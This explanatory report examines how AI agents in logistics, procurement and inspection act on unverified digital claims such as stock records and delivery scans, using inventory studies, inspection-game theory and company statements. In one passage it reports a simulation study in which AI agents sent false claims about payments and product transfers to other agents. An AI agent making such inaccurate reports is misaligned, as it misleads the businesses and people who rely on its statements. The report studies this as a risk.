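# AI Agents in Supply Chains, Inspections and Environmental Monitoring, and the Risk of Acting on Unverified Reports

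## How a digital claim leads to a physical action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as email, ordering systems and payment cards. Companies use AI agents to reorder stock, book trucks and reroute shipments. Agents also help schedule inspections and process delivery and compliance reports. All of this work relies on digital claims, which are records, messages, images or sensor readings about the physical world, such as "delivered", "40 vials in stock" or "within the emission limit". A trigger is the rule or decision by which a claim leads to an action.

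A program can't establish facts about the outside world by computation alone, so an agent has to trust some source. This limit is known as the oracle problem. If the source is wrong, a truck may leave or a plant may stop before anyone makes a physical check, which means observing the thing itself without relying on whoever made the claim.

Most agents have no body, and they move things by getting others to move them. An email goes to a supplier, a booking to a haulier, a work order to an inspector, a command to a machine. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, describe AI in the energy industry that detects a maintenance need, sends out a service crew with spare parts and reschedules operations around the repair. (Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply-chain software.)

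Since February 2026, agents have also been able to hire strangers through RentAHuman, a marketplace that offers to send a person to inspect a shopfront or collect a package. Agents still make little use of it. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that of 779 listings that one researcher studied, 676 were labelled "human" and only 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, though the labels cannot be verified from the public data. Even with a person on site, the agent receives a photograph or a video, which is another digital claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists authenticating workers' evidence among the problems that such marketplaces still have to solve.

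### Fixed rules, recommendations and agents that act

Software was triggering physical actions long before AI agents existed. KESQ's *The rise of agentic AI in supply chains* (2026), which draws on the logistics company AMS Fulfillment, gives the standard example of a fixed rule. When stock falls below a set level, the system orders 500 units, even if the supplier is out of stock. Such a rule acts on the stock figure whether or not it is correct, but the damage it can do is easy to foresee because it can only order 500 units of that product.

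A second kind of software recommends actions and leaves people to take them. BCG's *How AI Agents Are Transforming Supply Chains* describes agents that draft plans, which supply-chain staff then verify and usually approve. How well this catches mistakes depends on what staff check the plans against. If a stock record is wrong and the agent relied on it, a planner who checks the draft against the same record will probably approve the mistake.

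An agent that acts starts from a goal, such as keeping a product in stock at a fair price. In the KESQ example, the agent finds a new supplier when the old one runs out and places the order itself. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports a broader example from the logistics company C.H. Robinson, which says its system handles shipments from order creation through carrier selection, routing and delivery to carrier payment. IBM's *AI agents in the supply chain* leaves each organisation to define the rules for autonomous actions. Typical guardrails include a budget cap on each order.

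Many companies mix these arrangements. An SAP executive told TechTarget that businesses still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect promises to customers, while many lower-impact decisions can run "lights out", with nobody involved. That seems sensible, but companies rely on data to tell which decisions need approval. If a false record makes a large decision look small, nobody is asked to approve it.

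### One pallet in five steps

A pallet of cetuximab, a cancer medicine that pharmacies keep at 2–8°C, is on its way to the central pharmacy of a hypothetical hospital. Several of the hospital's weak points appear in studies of real supply chains.

The inventory system shows 40 vials, but the cold room holds only four because someone took boxes without scanning them. The missing 36 are phantom stock, goods that are recorded but not on the shelf. As long as the record stays at 40, nothing triggers an order.

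Stock records are often wrong. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared about 140,000 stock records with physical counts in 11 British supermarkets whose ordering system uses those records. They found that 35.3% of the records were correct, 39.4% showed more stock than the store had, and 25.3% showed less. Hospital pharmacies may well count more carefully than grocers do, but their automatic reordering also depends on accurate records. Anyone who opens the cold room could notice a discrepancy, but formal counts in these supermarkets were about 150 days apart on average.

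**The agent's decision.** After a pharmacist corrects the stock record, the agent must respond to a shortage by choosing a supplier, a quantity and a date. It relies on further claims to do this, including the supplier's message that a pallet is ready and the agent's own notes on what it ordered last week. If the notes omit an order already in transit, the hospital gets two pallets. A human buyer who remembers the first order could catch the mistake, as could the supplier's sales staff, unless the supplier has also replaced them with an agent.

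Deloitte describes logistics agents that collect and compare bids from carriers, check them against contracts and policies, and book a truck on their own. A carrier may falsely claim that its trailer has working refrigeration, or an impostor may claim to be the carrier. In Deloitte's account of supply disruptions, agents pass only novel or high-risk cases to people. Under that rule, a false bid that looks like every other bid would not reach a person. The first person in a position to notice would be the dock worker who loads the trailer and can feel whether it is cold, so she needs the authority to refuse to load it.

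*Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal* followed vaccine shipments with temperature monitors and recorded 137 hours above 8°C in summer. Central and provincial stores and the transport between them accounted for 73% of those hours. On one summer leg, the load was too warm for 71% of the monitored time. In winter, a journey on another route took 54.5 hours instead of about five, but temperatures stayed within range during the delay.

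A tracking status of "in transit" would have been true on both routes without showing the heat or the delay. The driver knows about a delay and a temperature logger in the box records heat, but the agent can't use either piece of information unless someone has connected it to the agent's systems.

A delivery driver scans a code and uploads a photograph as proof of delivery. *The AI-Powered Operating Layer Has Arrived* (2026), a Logistics Viewpoints article from inside the shipment-tracking company FourKites, lists what shipment data can set off in other departments. Confirmation of delivery can trigger an early-payment discount, and estimated arrival times feed dock and production schedules. Previously, according to the article, one person pulled a report, a second verified it and a third acted on it. The article presents the end of these handoffs as a gain. For most shipments it probably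 is, but it also removes the person who verified the report.

If the scan was false, the hospital pays for medicine it does not have and adds a pallet of it to its stock record. Later decisions based on that record then repeat the error. The pharmacist who receives the goods can prevent this by opening the boxes.

Chains of agents make such errors harder to trace. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between agents, points out that a false claim accepted at one step becomes a premise for every later agent in the chain.

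Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how well another AI model, acting as an auditor, could trace an error to its origin afterwards. The experiment simulated a six-step supply chain, from raw-material certificate to shop, with one AI agent at each step. Arslan planted a single defect in each faulty case, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and asked the auditor to name the step where it had entered. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, no agent had named the true origin in 59.5% of the cases analysed. In those cases, the auditor found the origin 4.1% of the time when given the agents' reports, compared with 20% for a random guess, and 60.3% of the time when given the raw documents.

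Much of the error came from one line in the agents' reports, their own guess at the origin. When Arslan deleted that line, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agents had guessed wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had guessed right. The agents ran on small models, but stronger auditors showed the same dependence on wrong guesses. Nobody in the experiment could open a crate to check the raw documents against the goods.

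### Where false claims come from

The missing vials in the cold room were an honest error by someone who forgot to scan. Rekik and colleagues found larger errors for products that stores restocked more often, which makes sense because each delivery is another chance to miscount or misplace something. If the same holds for agents, an agent that orders smaller amounts more often may make the records it depends on less accurate.

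**Stale data** were correct when recorded but are now out of date. Mercury, a company that ships temperature-controlled medical goods, told TechTarget that the first version of its internal chatbot failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. The company disconnected the tool from its wider data and rebuilt the training set from verified current documents. In the pallet example, the truck could go to a cold room that is now full because yesterday's note correctly listed it as having space.

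**Fraud by an outsider** covers a thief who poses as a haulier and a supplier who bills for goods it never shipped. Digital signatures help against the thief if he lacks the real haulier's keys, but they don't help against the supplier. *PCM* notes that a signature proves who sent a message, and the sender is the party whose claims are in doubt.

The last source is **a false statement by the agent itself**. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails that AI agents sent one another while running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They checked claims against the simulator's logs and found 137 false claims about payments and 70 about product transfers. The agents could have checked all the payment claims in their bank ledger, and in 73% of those cases the agent had read the ledger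 within the previous simulated day. No tool could confirm the transfer claims, but the agent had been a party to the supposed transfer and had its own notes.

Li and colleagues could not establish intent, and poor record-keeping may explain much of this. But an email that wrongly announces a shipment has the same effect on the recipient whether the agent lied or lost track.

A single sentence from an agent can also be wrong in several ways. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) identifies three conditions that a report about a user's emails must meet: the agent called the email service, the service returned those results, and the agent described them correctly. "The carrier has confirmed pickup" depends on similar conditions. The agent may never have written to the carrier, or the carrier may have confirmed only the booking.

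### False alarms and false all-clears

A false claim can cause an unnecessary action or prevent a necessary one. Both happen in ordinary stock control. If the record shows too little stock, the system orders goods the store already has, and if it shows too much, the system orders too late and the shelf stays empty.

The second error is harder to catch because staff see a needless delivery arrive, but a missing order produces no truck or invoice for them to notice. Rekik and colleagues arranged a full stock count in a quasi-experiment with a matched pair of stores and found that it raised sales by about 11% over the next two months. All of the gain came from products whose records had shown too much stock. Two stores are weak evidence for the exact figure, but the increase is consistent with overstated records having prevented needed orders.

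The relative harm of false alarms and false all-clears varies by setting. A temperature logger that wrongly reports heat leads a pharmacy to destroy good medicine, and one that misses real heat lets damaged medicine reach patients. A false pollution alarm wastes an inspector's day, while a false reading below the limit keeps the inspector away from a plant that needed a visit, possibly for years. An agent that double-checks only the claims it is about to act on will catch some false alarms but no false all-clears.

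### What nobody can undo

How much a false claim matters depends on the action it triggers. A buyer can usually cancel an order before dispatch, and can often recover a mistaken payment from a supplier she knows. Turning a truck around uses fuel and takes hours. If a warehouse releases cargo to an impostor, getting it back depends on finding him. The operator of a plant can restart it after a needless shutdown but cannot recover the lost output, and material inside the equipment may spoil during the shutdown. The effects of leaving a plant running during a real leak are no easier to reverse.

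Spoiled medicine can't be restored, and refrigerated products vary widely in how long they last at room temperature. Aleidi, Alomair and colleagues (2025) collected limits for 150 of them in *Stability of Refrigerated Medications at Room Temperature*. The limit is four hours for thiotepa, a cancer medicine, eight hours for cetuximab, 72 hours for two hepatitis B vaccines, and 28 days below 30°C for most forms of insulin aspart. Limits can also differ between brands with the same active ingredient. One brand of the eye medicine aflibercept has a limit of 24 hours and another has a limit of three days, so an agent that looks up the ingredient instead of the brand may apply the wrong limit.

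Testing a product after it has been exposed to heat is not a full remedy either. *Mean kinetic temperature evaluations through simulated temperature excursions*, a study of solid oral medicines, notes that such a test shows whether the product meets its specification at that moment, but not how much shelf life remains.

These limits also show when an agent's speed is dangerous. Gieger and Metzger write that detecting a problem and acting on it once took days and can now take minutes, and they warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and at greater scale. But a fast decision does harm only if the action becomes irreversible before the result of a physical check arrives.

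Suppose an agent books a delivery for six in the evening because a false record shows space in the cold room, and the driver leaves the cetuximab on a warm dock. The medicine reaches its limit for time out of refrigeration at two in the morning, but the pharmacist doesn't arrive until seven. The verification lag, which is the time between acting on a claim and learning whether it was true, is five hours too long. A night porter with a key to the cold room could have saved the pallet. It would still have spoiled if the agent had spent an extra hour on its decision but kept the same delivery time.

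Speed matters where slow paperwork used to give people time to check. If a planner took until the next morning to book a truck, the evening stock count could correct a wrong record first. An agent that books within a minute removes that chance. Speed also helps when the alarm is real. If the cold room fails at six, a person or a system has to move the cetuximab before two.

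## Theory: what it costs to act on claims nobody has checked

A hospital that receives a thousand deliveries a month can't have a pharmacist open every box, so it has to decide which claims to accept, which to check and how soon to check them. Theory helps because the harm from a false claim depends on things a hospital can estimate, such as how much a dishonest supplier stands to gain and how long an error usually stays hidden.

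### Paying on "delivered"

The oracle problem is easiest to see in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A buyer could put money into a smart contract that releases it to the supplier when the goods arrive. *Oracle*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains that a smart contract can read only what is already on the blockchain, so an outside service has to report the delivery to it. This service, called an oracle, can be software or a person. The oracle signs its messages, but CSIRO acknowledges that the contract can't fully validate their contents.

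If 5% of the deliveries that a courier scans as complete never arrived, a smart contract that pays on the scan will pay for missing goods 5% of the time, however good its code is. An AI agent that pays invoices can also compare the scan with a photograph or the carrier's tracking data, but those are digital claims too, and they often come from the same driver.

Using more reporters can reduce errors. CSIRO describes oracles that combine several sources by vote, and sites that install extra sensors so that the contract can compare their readings. If three reporters are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three read the driver's scan, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and their agreement makes the scan look better supported than it is.

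Reporters may also lie, so designers of oracles try to set payments that reward honesty. Suppose each of the three reporters earns $1 for agreeing with the majority. If the other two report that the parcel was delivered, the third earns $1 by agreeing and nothing by disagreeing, whether or not the parcel has arrived. No reporter therefore gains by breaking from the other two, even when they are lying.

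In *On the Robustness of Blockchain-Based Oracle Mechanisms*, Mueller-Frank and Xiong (2025) look for payment schemes in which every equilibrium leads to the true answer, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. They consider only equilibria that survive slight doubts about the facts or about what other reporters know, since an attacker could spread such doubts. They prove that no scheme meets this standard if it bases pay only on the reports and pays in money that is worth the same whether the final answer was true or false.

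Some oracle services pay in their own digital coin, whose price may fall if the service gives false answers. Mueller-Frank and Xiong show that this makes honest schemes possible, but the options are limited if everyone reports at the same time. For a yes-or-no question such as "was it delivered?", any fixed rule that meets their standard then leaves the decision to one reporter, as long as an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. Picking one reporter at random and accepting her answer shares out that power, but with ten reporters, a single liar gets a false answer accepted 10% of the time.

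Voting in turn avoids both problems. Suppose three reporters vote one after another, each sees the earlier votes, and each earns one coin for siding with the final majority. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and earns a coin either way, so he picks the true answer to keep the coin valuable. The second reporter can foresee this, so if the first has lied, she votes for the truth, expecting the third to side with her and the coin to keep its value. The first reporter therefore expects the truth to win whatever he does, so he votes for it to earn his coin.

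This suits an election result, which many people can look up, better than a pallet that one driver left on one dock. Pay can only elicit the answer from reporters who know it, or nearly know it. The price of a coin would hardly move over a single pallet, and a large enough bribe would outweigh the incentive to report honestly. Hospitals also pay in ordinary money, which keeps its value whether or not the medicine arrived. But they can base payment on something other than reports. If a pharmacist opens the box and finds it empty, the hospital can refuse to pay and penalise the supplier.

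### How often to check

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between someone who has a reason to break a rule and someone with limited means of checking. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir trace the field from arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a supplier bills a hospital for a box he never sent. He gains g if he gets away with it and loses F if the hospital catches him. If the hospital checks a share p of deliveries, a lie earns him (1 − p) × g − p × F on average, which falls to zero when p = g/(g + F). With g = $100 and F = $900, that threshold is 10%, because on average nine out of ten lies would earn him $100 each and the tenth would cost him $900.

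In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold for a state that might break an arms control treaty. The threshold is a probability of detection, so if a check exposes only half of false claims, the hospital has to check 20% of deliveries. The threshold also rises with the supplier's gain from lying. If he can gain $900 from a lie and the penalty stays the same, a 10% chance of detection leaves him $720 ahead per lie on average, and deterring him takes a 50% chance. Avenhaus notes that inspectors need to put more effort where violators have more to gain, and that violations also concentrate there.

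If a check costs the hospital c and prevents a loss of L whenever it exposes a false claim, checking pays for itself once the share of false claims exceeds c/L. With c = $20 and L = $1,000, the threshold is 2%.

These two calculations explain why some suppliers still lie. If every supplier were honest, the hospital would save $20 a box by not checking. Once it stopped, lying would be profitable again, some suppliers would start, and the hospital would have a reason to check. Neither side gains by changing course when the hospital checks 10% of deliveries and 2% of claims are false.

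If the penalty F rises to $1,900, the hospital needs to check only 5% of deliveries, but 2% of claims are still false, because that share depends only on what a check costs the hospital and what catching a false claim saves it. Cheaper checks do reduce the share of false claims, to 1% if a check costs $10. Larger penalties would also reduce it if the hospital kept the money, since catching a false claim would then be worth more.

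Avenhaus applied a model of this second kind to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers that inspectors check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. He reports that Munich's actual checking rate roughly matched the prediction. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often spot inspectors before being checked. A supplier who works out that the hospital opens boxes only on Tuesdays can avoid checks in the same way.

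### Announcing the checks in advance

So far the hospital has decided each time whether a check is worth $20. It does much better if it can commit to a checking rate and suppliers believe it. Suppose it announces that it will open slightly more than 10% of boxes, chosen at random, even if it keeps finding nothing wrong. Lying then loses a supplier money on average, so a supplier who works this out stays honest.

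| 1,000 deliveries | Boxes checked | False claims | Cost of checks | Loss from missed false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decides each time | 100 | 20 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Hospital commits in advance | just over 100 | 0 | about $2,000 | $0 | about $2,000 |

The hospital opens almost the same number of boxes in both cases, but with the commitment, suppliers can no longer hope for a lapse. A successful scheme looks like a waste of money. After a year in which every box was full, a manager will see a bill of $2,000 a month and no false claims, and if she cuts the checks, suppliers can profit from lying again. Software can make the commitment easier to keep by choosing the boxes at random, though someone can always change the setting. The calculation also holds only if the checker wants the truth, which is doubtful when factories hire their own pollution auditors,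 as they did in Gujarat, India.

A fixed number of checks creates another problem when the other side can count how many are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has to spread a limited number of visits over a longer period while the other side sees each one. If the inspector can visit a plant only once in three weeks, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation, the best plan gives a 25% chance of a visit in each of the first two weeks and a 50% chance in the last. The last week gets a higher chance because an early visit leaves the remaining weeks unguarded.

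Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to such a plan, the plant obeys the rules as long as a visit remains, but nothing deters it from breaking them after the last one. A hospital that budgets for exactly 100 checks a month has the same weakness if a supplier can keep count. The hospital can avoid this by giving each delivery an independent 10% chance of a check, though its monthly bill will then vary.

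Von Stengel also proves that the inspector's best plan does not depend on how many violations the plant intends, provided the penalty is proportional to what each violation would have earned the plant. This is useful because inspectors rarely learn what happened in the weeks they did not visit.

### Why penalties don't stop honest mistakes

Deterrence works on people who weigh the gain from a false claim against the penalty. The person who took vials from the cold room without scanning them gained nothing and made no such calculation. Raising the penalty from $900 to $9,000 might make staff somewhat more careful, but it might also lead them to hide mistakes they notice later.

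Avenhaus also considered honest offenders (passengers who own a monthly ticket but leave it at home) and reported that they do not significantly change the ticket model's results. I expect honest mistakes to matter more in stock records, where they are common.

Checking 10% of deliveries finds only about 10% of honest mistakes and has no effect on the rest. But if mistakes are common enough, more checking pays for itself. Suppose 5% of boxes are missing because of honest mistakes. Each check still costs $20 but now saves $50 on average, so the hospital should open every box, which would also deter the liars.

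False statements by AI agents, such as the payment claims in Li and colleagues' simulation, are a similar case if the agent has lost track of the facts. A fine can't deter an error the agent hasn't detected, but it may still lead the company that runs the agent to prevent such errors, for example by making the agent check the bank ledger before it writes to a supplier.

Checks can be wrong too. In Avenhaus's treaty model, the only harm from checking is a false alarm, which hurts both sides. That harm is enough for some violations to continue, because an inspector who expects honesty would rather not check than risk a false alarm. The parties comply again if the inspector always checks and announces in advance how strict the test will be. A stricter test misses fewer violations but accuses more honest parties, so the inspector's best choice is the mildest test that still deters violations.

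### Errors nobody has found yet

The gain from a false claim often grows with time. Rothenstein and Zamir describe a plant that saves more money the longer it lets sewage run into rivers or lakes. Avenhaus models such cases with less reliable inspections during the year and a thorough one at the end. Suppose a plant saves $1,000 a day by polluting and pays a $200,000 fine when an inspector finds out. If the only inspection comes after 365 days, the plant gains $165,000. If inspectors find the pollution within 200 days, the plant gains nothing.

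Delay also matters when nobody is cheating, because wrong actions pile up before anyone discovers them. On average, the number still undiscovered is:

wrong actions not yet discovered = actions per hour × share that are false × verification lag in hours

By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of undiscovered wrong actions equals the rate at which they occur multiplied by the average time taken to discover them. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and 0.5% of them rest on false claims, which makes five wrong actions an hour. With a verification lag of 24 hours, 120 wrong actions are undiscovered at any moment. Shortening the lag to ten minutes reduces that to about 0.8. A clerk who takes ten actions an hour, with the same error rate and a 24-hour lag, has about one undiscovered wrong action at any moment.

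These figures are illustrative. They assume that the pace and error rate stay constant and that someone eventually discovers every error. A shorter lag helps only if people can still undo the action, and it doesn't prevent any of the five errors an hour.

The average lag can also mislead. Suppose 90% of wrong actions are discovered within ten minutes and the other 10% take 30 days. On average, about 361 wrong actions are then undiscovered at any given time, and all but one of them are in the slow group. False all-clears are likely to be in that group, because no truck arrives to reveal the mistake.

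The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't make another more likely. Agents that share a stock file or a supplier's data feed can all be wrong at the same time. Suppose that instead of five scattered errors an hour, a faulty feed makes all 1,000 actions wrong in one hour out of every 200. The error rate is still 0.5%, and with a 24-hour lag the average number of undiscovered errors is still 120. But almost 89% of the time the actual number is zero, and the rest of the time it is usually 1,000. A manager who samples a few ordinary days would conclude that the system makes no mistakes.

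Finding errors quickly matters much more in this case. If someone discovers the first error after ten minutes and stops the agents, they will have taken about 167 wrong actions, compared with all 1,000 if discovery takes 24 hours.

### Phantom stock

Some errors prevent their own detection. Suppose a shop's record shows eight packs of a product, the shelf holds none, and the system reorders when the record falls to five. The record falls only when a customer buys a pack, and nobody can do that while the shelf is empty. So the record stays at eight and the system places no order until someone corrects the record.

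In *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, Kang and Gershwin (2004) simulated how a shop gets into this state. Their shop sells about ten units of one product a day. When the stock on record plus any units already on order falls to 41, the system orders 50 more, which arrive three days later. The shop expects to sell 30 units while it waits, so it has 11 to spare. With accurate records, only 0.5% of demand goes unmet.

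If one unit disappears every ten days through unrecorded theft or damage, a loss of 1% of demand, the 11 spare units last about 110 days. The shelf then starts to run empty before each delivery, and the empty spells grow longer as the gap between recorded and actual stock widens. Eventually the record stays above the reorder point while the shelf is empty, so ordering stops. Averaged over 500 simulated years, a 1% loss left 17% of demand unmet, and a 2.4% loss left more than half unmet.

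Faster deliveries made the problem worse, because a shop that can restock quickly keeps fewer spare units and a small loss uses them up sooner. With instant delivery, a 1% loss left three-quarters of demand unmet, and ordering stopped after 95 days on average. The same record errors are likely to do more harm to companies that use AI agents to run on less stock.

In the simulation, nobody notices an empty shelf for a year, so the results are too pessimistic for a shop whose staff walk the aisles. They may be more accurate for a warehouse where people rarely look. A 1% loss is realistic, though. Kang and Gershwin cite a survey in which European retailers lost about 1% of their sales without knowing how. They also describe a test in which two companies set the records for one best-selling product to the exact count in dozens of shops. Eight weeks later, the shops held less than their records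 showed, by an average of 5% of sales.

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer. That figure includes small errors and records that showed too little stock, so the share of products at risk of phantom stock was much lower. Kang and Gershwin cite an earlier report on a similar number of records from a leading retailer, in which 20% were wrong by six units or more.

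DeHoratius and Raman also found that differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in errors, and differences between product categories for 26.4%. Most of the variation was therefore among products in the same category and the same store, so a company can't solve the problem just by finding its careless stores. Inventory audits were among the factors associated with more accurate records.

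Kang and Gershwin compared several remedies. Counting the stock twice a year helped a lot. Holding more stock was a poor substitute, because the shop had to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 to cope with a 1% loss, and to 145 for a 3% loss. Subtracting the expected loss from the record every day worked well, but only if the estimate was good. When the shop estimated a 3% loss and the true loss was also 3%, it failed to meet 2.2% of demand. If the true loss was only 1%, the same estimate left it with more than twice as much stock as it needed.

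They also tried setting the inventory record to zero after any day without a sale. This makes sense for a product that sells ten units a day, but it triggers needless orders for a slow seller. Sudden orders can cause larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, known as the bullwhip effect.

DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage (2008), in *Retail inventory management when records are inaccurate*, propose a more flexible version of this idea. Their software treats the stock level as a set of probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a product sells two packs a day on average, and there is a 5% chance that the eight packs on record don't exist. If the packs were there, about 14% of days would pass without a sale. After one day without a sale, the chance that the shelf is empty rises to 28%, after two to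 74% and after three to about 95%.

An AI agent could use these probabilities to decide when to ask for a physical check. Suppose a check costs $2 and would prevent a $10 loss if the shelf is empty. The check is worth making once the chance of an empty shelf passes 20%, which in this example happens after the first day without a sale. An agent that trusts the record may instead conclude that customers have lost interest and lower the reorder point.

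Sales give much less warning of an empty shelf when a product sells slowly. If a product sells once a month, three days without a sale raise the chance that the shelf is empty only from 5% to 5.5%. The agent would need to see months without a sale before it had good reason to send someone to look.

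## Surveys and company statements: what agents are said to do today

The harm that phantom stock or a false delivery scan can do through AI agents depends on what companies let those agents do. Most public information on this comes from the companies themselves or from firms that sell them software and advice. It often does not make clear whether an agent recommends actions, acts within limits or acts alone.

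### Walmart's replenishment

In *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner tells manufacturers that Walmart uses AI agents to replenish stock and reroute shipments autonomously. The firm gives no source, and Walmart's own statements are more mixed.

In July 2025, Walmart described Self-Healing Inventory, a system it uses in Mexico (Walmart, 2025). When one store has too much of a product, the system automatically redirects supply to stores that need it more. Walmart says this has saved more than $55 million. The article lists this system separately from Walmart's "Agentic AI Tools", which answer employees' questions about missing items and recommend what to do next.

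Later statements are closer to the law firm's claim. In December 2025, Walmart described agents that make "micro-decisions" about delivery routes and driver assignments and adjust them when a new order appears or road conditions change. It added that employees stay in the loop. Indira Uppuluri, who runs supply chain technology at Walmart, told Supply Chain Dive that forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules when demand surges. She said Walmart's systems can correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention".

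Walmart claims that software reroutes goods and changes replenishment schedules by itself. It is less clear whether an AI agent or an older forecasting program makes the replenishment decision. The best description is probably "acts within limits", but Walmart doesn't give the limits in these accounts, such as the largest order the software can place without approval.

Self-Healing Inventory works from stock levels, so it would presumably count phantom stock as real. If a store's records show a surplus of nappies that it doesn't have, its next delivery could go to another store. The $55 million figure doesn't show how often this happens.

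### Flexport's 40%

Foley & Lardner also write that agents at Flexport, a company that arranges freight for other businesses, autonomously manage about 40% of its freight forwarding operations. *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post by CallSphere, which sells AI phone agents, gives the same figure and attributes it to a March 2026 Flexport announcement. Searches found no Flexport statement containing the figure.

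Flexport (2026) announced several agents in February. One audits past customs filings for mistakes, and another combines shipments from different suppliers in one container. Customers choose whether to favour cost, speed or emissions, and Flexport then carries out the consolidation. The announcement does not give the share of operations that agents handle.

Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, also spoke about agents at the TPM shipping conference. The Loadstar reports that he had declared a "code red" to make teams build them quickly and that he described the company's priority as "Can we build the AI?" These remarks fit poorly with the claim that agents already run 40% of the company's operations, though they don't rule it out. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it could mean 40% of shipments, tasks or messages. Without a source or a definition, it shouldn't count as evidence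 of how much freight work agents do.

Flexport does publish an error rate. Petersen said that errors in its customs filings fell from 1.8% to 0.2% after an AI system began reviewing entries before submission. Staff had previously rechecked only a small percentage of entries. The improvement may be real, but the figure comes from the company, which doesn't explain how it counts errors. The figure also covers only paperwork, and a filing can match every document and still be false, for example if the supplier's invoice lists cotton shirts and the box holds polyester ones.

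### Booking freight and asking where it is

C.H. Robinson, a logistics company whose system handles shipments from order to payment, publishes more detail than most. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that its hundreds of connected agents process orders in 90 seconds and make appointments automatically at 42,000 locations. An appointment commits a truck and a loading dock to a time, so the agents' decisions have physical effects even though people still drive the trucks.

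C.H. Robinson's work on international freight is less advanced. In October 2026, the company reported that agents had calculated and delivered more than 80,000 price quotes for ocean and air cargo, each in two to three minutes. Agents that manage ocean bookings had been running only in China, and only since August, but the company expected to use them worldwide in early 2027. Its technology chief said that it still had to automate some of the steps. In customs work, an agent extracts data from documents and the system requests any that are missing, while human brokers concentrate on validation. The agents' independence therefore varies by task within this one business, from issuing quotes by themselves to preparing customs documents for a person.

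The booking agents also change whose claims the company relies on. C.H. Robinson says that a customer agrees to a quote, but the customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer might have 50 suppliers. Before using agents, the company had tried for about ten years to automate booking requests and had automated only about 5% of them. If agents now handle the rest, they will have to accept statements such as "the goods are ready on Tuesday" from thousands of suppliers whom C.H. Robinson may not know well.

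A missed pickup illustrates the problem. In January 2026, C.H. Robinson announced agents that track down missed pickups and decide how to keep the freight moving. Slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) presented in May show an agent asking a carrier whether it picked up a shipment that has no pickup confirmation. The carrier replies that the product was not ready, and the agent decides the next steps. People handle exceptions.

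The carrier's answer may well be true, but a carrier whose driver never turned up has a reason to give the same answer. If the agent accepts the answer, it may postpone the next pickup while the goods sit on the dock. Calling the warehouse would help because it has no reason to protect the driver, although it may have its own reason to hide a late order.

Agents now make many such enquiries. McKinsey's *Code and cargo* describes an unnamed transport company that used 50 agents to automate 60% of its check calls, which update the status of cargo. Agents let a company ask about more shipments, but the company still learns only what the person on the phone knows and chooses to report.

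Uppuluri said that Walmart uses cameras and AI to inspect incoming stock, and that they could spot a squashed tomato or an expired date. Because Walmart runs the cameras, this is closer to a physical check than a photograph from the supplier's driver would be. It works only for problems a camera can see, so it might detect a crushed box of cetuximab but not one that had spent ten hours on a warm dock.

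Other products only pass on warnings. S&P Global (2025) reports that agents from the software company TradeLanes help exporters receive automated messages when a ship's schedule changes. The exporter then decides what to do. Agents that buy freight from carriers' agents are further from being used. Roy and Das (2026), in *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations*, propose that buyers own such agents, but they say small shippers still type each shipment into a carrier's website or app.

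### Suppliers, inspections and environmental paperwork

Dealing with suppliers involves more judgement, and the examples leave more of the work to people. Hexion, a chemicals manufacturer, told TechTarget that it plans six uses of AI in procurement over 18 months. One is an agent built in-house that draws on news and market subscriptions to help buyers decide faster. Deloitte describes a procurement agent that would manage routine purchasing from order to payment and resolve common problems, while people handle the complex negotiations. Deloitte names no company that uses this design.

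A buyer's agent can do harm even if it is not allowed to negotiate. If it falsely reports that a rival supplier has closed, the buyer may accept a higher price or order more than she needs. She can call the rival to check, but she is less likely to if the agent has confidently summarized several articles that all copied one source.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses AI to help choose inspection targets, and people carry out the inspections. Gieger and Metzger claim that AI in the energy industry goes further and sends out a repair crew by itself. They don't name a company that does this or say what limits the system has, so their example is weak evidence that the practice is common.

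In environmental compliance work, such as tracking permits and drafting emissions reports, software can gather figures from many documents for a person to check, as it can in customs work. It matters most whether an agent may submit a report as well as draft it. If it only drafts, an employee can compare the figures with the instrument readings at the plant before submitting the report.

### How surveys count agents

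McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on how to use AI, runs one of the most widely cited surveys of AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. The sample covered many industries and company sizes, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy.

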